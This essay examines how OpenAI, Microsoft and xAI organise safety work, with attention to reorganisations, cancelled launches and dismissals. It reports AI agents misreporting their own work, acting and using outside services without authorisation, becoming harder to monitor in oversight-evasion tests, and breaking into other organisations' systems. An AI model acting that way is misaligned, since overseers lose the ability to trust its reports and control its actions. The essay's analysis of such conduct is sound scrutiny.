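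Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the second order in May 2024, telling staff to "do security" when faced with a trade-off between security and another priority. Microsoft backed this order with more measures than the first. It embedded deputy chief information security officers in its product groups and linked them through a council under the company's chief information security officer. It also made security part of every employee's performance review. From July 2024, the board's assessment of each senior leader's security work would determine a third of the individual-performance part of their bonus.

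Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this to help, because leaders whose bonuses depend on growth alone will neglect whatever slows it. The amounts so far may be too small to change much. At Nadella's request, the board cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 by about $5m, roughly half, because of the security failures. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79m, mostly because of the value of his shares. Leaders whose wealth is mainly in shares have a strong reason to care about security only if investors punish breaches.

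By September 2024, Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working full-time on security. That figure measures effort, which Rae and Provan would call evidence of safety work. In July 2025, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into organisations around the world, after the company's first fix turned out to be incomplete. One failure in a company of that size can't show whether the new arrangement is better than the old one. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have been able to judge that, but the government had dismissed its members in January 2025.

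## OpenAI's reorganisations since 2023, and xAI

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff at least four times since May 2024, all under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, by contrast, took 22 years to repeat its order to put security first. OpenAI's history makes it possible to compare several arrangements within one company, although much else there changed at the same time.

### Superalignment and its promised computing power

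OpenAI created a team called Superalignment in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team. The team belonged to the research organisation and studied methods for future models. It didn't approve launches, and no product team was waiting for its results, so it doesn't fully fit any of the three arrangements.

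OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem, over the next four years. Computing is the company's main expense, so this was a large commitment, but it would matter less as the company grew. Suppose that a developer has 100 units of computing power, triples its total every year, and gives one team 20 units each year. The team's share falls from 20% in the first year to 6.7%, 2.2% and finally 0.7%. (The growth rate is invented, and 20 units every year is a generous reading of the promise.)

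Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and that it never came close to getting the 20% it had been promised. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

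Lawfare, a law and national security publication, thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But the team had also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, only for Altman to return within days. A team can lose its computing power because its leader lost a power struggle, even if the company's view of the danger hasn't changed. The US military's advice against relying on personal relationships would apply here.

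Three safety-minded directors lost their seats in OpenAI's November 2023 board dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, told Fortune (2024) that the dispute "sort of sealed the deal" for his doubts about OpenAI. He estimated that some 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, and that only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. He acknowledged that he didn't know what had happened behind the scenes.

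In August 2024 Altman restated the promise more loosely, saying that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That is a larger amount, but the promise is easier to keep because a company can count the filters on today's chatbot as a safety effort. When the allocation belongs to one team, that team's leader can at least complain if the computing resources don't arrive.

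### Two teams without a part in launches

AGI Readiness, a smaller team, advised OpenAI on how well the company and the rest of the world could handle more powerful AI. In October 2024 its head, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish, and to work on problems that affect the whole industry. He still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work, but wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

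OpenAI had set up another small team, Mission Alignment, a month earlier under Joshua Achiam, who reported directly to Altman. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company had described the team as helping to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A spokesperson later described it differently, as a support function that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. The team had six or seven members when OpenAI closed it in February 2026. OpenAI moved them to other jobs, made Achiam "chief futurist" and called the change a routine reorganisation.

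Neither team had a formal role in approving models, so closing them probably had little direct effect on launches. Mission Alignment's history is more useful as evidence about reporting lines. The team had the direct line to the chief executive that safety specialists often ask for, but the chief executive could still close the team. Reporting to the chief executive might have protected it better if other people's work had depended on its approval.

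### Safety moves under research

The July 2026 reorganisation affected staff who tested models before release. Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems since 2024 and was responsible for aligning models and assessing whether they were dangerous. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

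Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to his statement to Wired, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This aim addresses a common complaint in the responsible-AI interviews that product teams consult safety staff only when a model is nearly finished.

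This joined safety to research, not directly to product. Researchers decide how to train a model and want to make it more capable, while product staff turn it into something people will pay for. Placing safety staff with the researchers makes sense for dangers that arise before a launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Someone in charge of both teams can also delay training runs, as Glaese did in August, without first persuading another department.

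The disadvantage is that she must judge disputes between two groups while being responsible for the success of both. If a safety test threatens to delay a model, the delay also counts against her research. A research leader may be just as eager as a product head to finish the model, even if she worries less about next month's sales.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity,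 biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. At the time of the update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The OECD's entry on the team's closure doesn't resolve the dispute, because the OECD compiles such entries from news reports. The two sides agree that specialists in different parts of the organisation now lead the work, but disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. According to the original article, there was no sign that anyone had lost a job.

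Constantin worried mainly that no single team could now see all of a model's risks together. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain can, but a manager who receives three reports may see less than a group that works together every day. For example, a model might be fairly good at both hacking and improving itself, and each specialist could reasonably call the result acceptable without asking what the two abilities would do together. Srinivasan and colleagues' coding agents made a similar mistake when they kept to their own modules. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by saying who assesses the combined risk.

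### The argument for integration

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, defended the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team within days of it, in the Hyperdimensional article *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. He argued that a separate safety team acts as an internal regulator, which can set it against the engineers and lead them to dismiss even legitimate warnings. He added that the team may have too much to cover and become absorbed in compliance, as he believes happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He also suspected that someone whose team is meant to solve an enormous problem will start to believe that the whole company should answer to them.

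Ball also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate safety research from other AI research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique, and it helped make ChatGPT useful. He added that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter is the purpose of the whole company, and he thought safety should be too.

Some of this is persuasive. Engineers who know how a model works can often fix a fault faster than a separate team, and a safety method that also improves the product will spread without much pressure. But the comparison with a "Supercapabilities" team weakens his argument. A company doesn't need a team to remind people to build better models, because customers pay for them. Few pay for research on controlling systems that don't exist yet, so that work is easier to neglect when it is everyone's job.

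Ball is also wrong about the space shuttle accidents. He wrote that safety teams had raised concerns before both accidents and that NASA had ignored them. The inquiries found that engineers had raised the concerns, while the safety staff were absent or silent and often depended on the people they were supposed to check. These findings support independence more than integration.

A reader replied under the essay that Superalignment was a research project, like Anthropic's team that studies what happens inside models, and had never been a watchdog. Ball had already conceded that Superalignment did core research. The reader added that OpenAI had a separate trust and safety team that was closer to what Ball described, and agreed that engineers should normally handle the safety of the product they are building.

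The reader's distinction between a watchdog and a research project changes what we should learn from the closure. A company that closes a research project loses knowledge it might need in several years, rather than the check on launches that a watchdog provides. Its launches may go just as well in the meantime. Ball's case for integration fits the July 2026 change better, because that change moved people who test and protect current models. Even Ball thought some central oversight was essential.

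### One model released and the next one cancelled

OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious.

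On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

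Jain described a trade-off. A model that always stays within its instructions may give up at the first obstacle, while one that pushes past obstacles may do things nobody authorised. She said in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

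News reports attribute the decision to the company and name no person or committee. Jain gave the reasons but may not have made the decision. OpenAI's written rules leave such decisions to the leadership, so Altman or executives acting for him probably approved the cancellation. Who made the decision matters because OpenAI had something close to a precondition if Jain could have stopped the launch against Altman's wishes, but a service arrangement that worked on this occasion if she persuaded him.

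The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, could also have played a part. The Foundation says the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on AI testing for the US government, has joined the board and the committee. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors those agreements, considers this the most important concession the states obtained.

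On paper, those directors are close to the neutral judge that Dewatripont and Tirole's theory requires, but they depend on executives to tell them about problems in time. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the security breaches by OpenAI's agents and what role it had played since.

### Why the cancellation is hard to explain

The cancellation is good evidence that safety work had influence. Tests found a problem, and OpenAI cited it as the reason for cancelling a launch planned for the following weeks. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that cancelling on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference was embarrassing, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

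It is much harder to say why the test results mattered so much this time. The July reorganisation may have brought them to the right people sooner, as Chen hoped. But the reporting line alone can't explain why OpenAI cancelled this model, because the same line was in place when the company released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September despite its own worries about monitoring.

One likely explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a flawed product as well as a dangerous one. A business won't want an assistant that uses its software without permission and then misreports what it did. In the earlier launch example, the company and the public agreed about the test when the chance of a serious flaw was high enough. A safety team faces a harder case when customers would love a model that might harm other people.

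OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched at the conference the next day at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The company faced close outside scrutiny as well. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

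Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought a private company shouldn't be making it, since a competitor with the same test results might launch. He also considered the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were. He noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes that motive less likely.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", argued that the trial and error behind the company's success was now too dangerous. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style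 safeguards*).

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science before anyone built much more capable models, because he thought nobody yet knew how to make sure a model would choose safely when people weren't watching. The blogger Zvi, who has also written about Anthropic's policies, published long extracts with replies from former colleagues.

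Two of those replies came from former heads of disbanded teams. Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and still worked at OpenAI, called Robinson's point about professional safety engineering "substantial and correct". Brundage also agreed, and regretted helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He still thinks companies should learn from experience, but he doesn't think they should release models with known flaws. Another OpenAI employee replied that the approach had been a huge success, and that if scaling AI further has become too dangerous, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

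OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working with more outside testers and monitoring its models better. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said in The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI's cancellation of a model that week supported the claim. But Robinson complained about how carefully people work between launches, and a company can cancel one model and still be careless with its test environments.

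Robinson wrote much of the rulebook and still concluded that the rules weren't enough. His main concern was that OpenAI lacked people with the right experience, and moving the safety team to another part of the company wouldn't supply them. He is one witness with strong views, but he had seen more launches than almost anyone else who has spoken publicly.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment and Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information.

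The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises later reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A September article had revealed that Astra's design makes some of its reasoning harder for people to see, and OpenAI looked for the source. It suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting messages. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones.

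The researchers deny breaking the rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

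In an open letter, the three said that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts, and they denied being the source of the article about Astra's design. They also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

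OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In their note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They agreed that models should remain possible to monitor, as part of an industry-wide commitment, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

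Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and both sides have reputations to protect. A company is entitled to keep its model designs secret, and a leak could help a less careful competitor. But the dismissals can affect safety work even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell outside testers will tell them less, and they will find fewer problems. A written list of what staff may share, with someone outside the research hierarchy to settle doubtful cases, would protect the company's secrets and make staff less afraid to talk to testers.

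All of this is consistent with the cancelled launch, because a company can take its test results seriously and still restrict what its testers tell outsiders. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru was also about what researchers could tell people outside the company.

### What else changed at OpenAI

Each change to the safety teams coincided with others that could have had the same effects.

| Change | What else was happening |
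|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, May 2024 | Both team leaders leave, six months after the fight over Altman's job. OpenAI launches GPT-4o, a major new model, in the same week. |
| OpenAI closes AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Brundage leaves. OpenAI raises $6.6bn, shortly after its chief technology officer resigns. |
| OpenAI closes Mission Alignment, February 2026 | OpenAI begins testing adverts in ChatGPT. |
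| Safety teams move under research, July 2026 | Heidecke leaves. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, and its agents attack Hugging Face. |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI releases three other GPT-6 models in a month and plans to sell shares to the public. Florida, the Senate and customers are all paying attention to its safety record. |

Release speed alone could explain much of the friction. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the September launches came "at breakneck speed". A team that once had months to test a model will feel ignored if it gets only weeks, even if its reporting line and budget stay the same.

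Departures can cause reorganisations as well as result from them. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed as their leaders left, and a company may see little point in keeping a small team built around one or two people. A company that wants to continue the work should be able to name a successor.

The planned share sale has less predictable effects. Investors may reward quick model releases but may also punish a company whose agents break into government systems. The Financial Times story described the Preparedness changes as streamlining before the sale. The cancellation weeks later could have been an attempt to reassure the same investors.

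OpenAI has changed its safety teams' reporting lines, budgets and leaders, but its leadership and board have kept the right to decide on launches since the company adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's history therefore includes no example of a safety team that can stop a launch by itself.

### xAI and safety as everyone's job

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has had far fewer people working on safety. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. A month earlier, CNN reported that several safety staff, including the head of product safety, had left shortly before a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. A former employee told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders and describe the company as of early 2026.

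Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, not the task of a powerless "fake department" set up to calm outsiders. He said that his other companies Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either and still made the safest cars and rockets. Part of this criticism is fair and fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, since an AI company could hire 50 safety researchers and then ignore them.

The comparison with SpaceX is weaker. The company has had a vice president for build and flight reliability, which sounds a lot like a senior safety post. NASA had to certify SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft before astronauts could fly in it regularly, and the US government licenses the company's launches. Carmakers have to meet federal safety standards, and independent organisations crash-test Tesla's cars. Engineers at SpaceX and Tesla can share responsibility for safety because outsiders will check the result.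 AI models usually face no equivalent test before public release.

xAI has also turned to more formal controls when something went wrong. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and had got around its normal review. It promised checks to stop employees changing those instructions without a review, and a team to monitor Grok day and night. In other words, xAI responded with a release gate and a group of people with a specific job. Its draft safety framework from February 2025 had likewise proposed a named owner for each major risk.

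The image scandal was a more serious failure. Over several weeks from late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The harm was easy to foresee and appeared immediately, so a product team that took responsibility for it could have caught it without specialist knowledge of AI.

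Still, xAI isn't a good test of making safety everyone's job. CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on what Grok could produce. If the person in charge wants fewer safeguards, embedded engineers will probably build fewer, but a separate safety team would struggle too. A better test would be a company whose leaders clearly wanted strong safeguards and gave the work to ordinary engineers.

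SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. Jackson lists it among the companies with a strong incentive to rush out models because they are behind. Musk has since supported calls for slower AI development, and xAI joined other developers in signing a voluntary safety pledge at the White House around the start of October. If safety is everyone's job at xAI, keeping the pledge will depend on engineers whose managers also want them to catch up with OpenAI.
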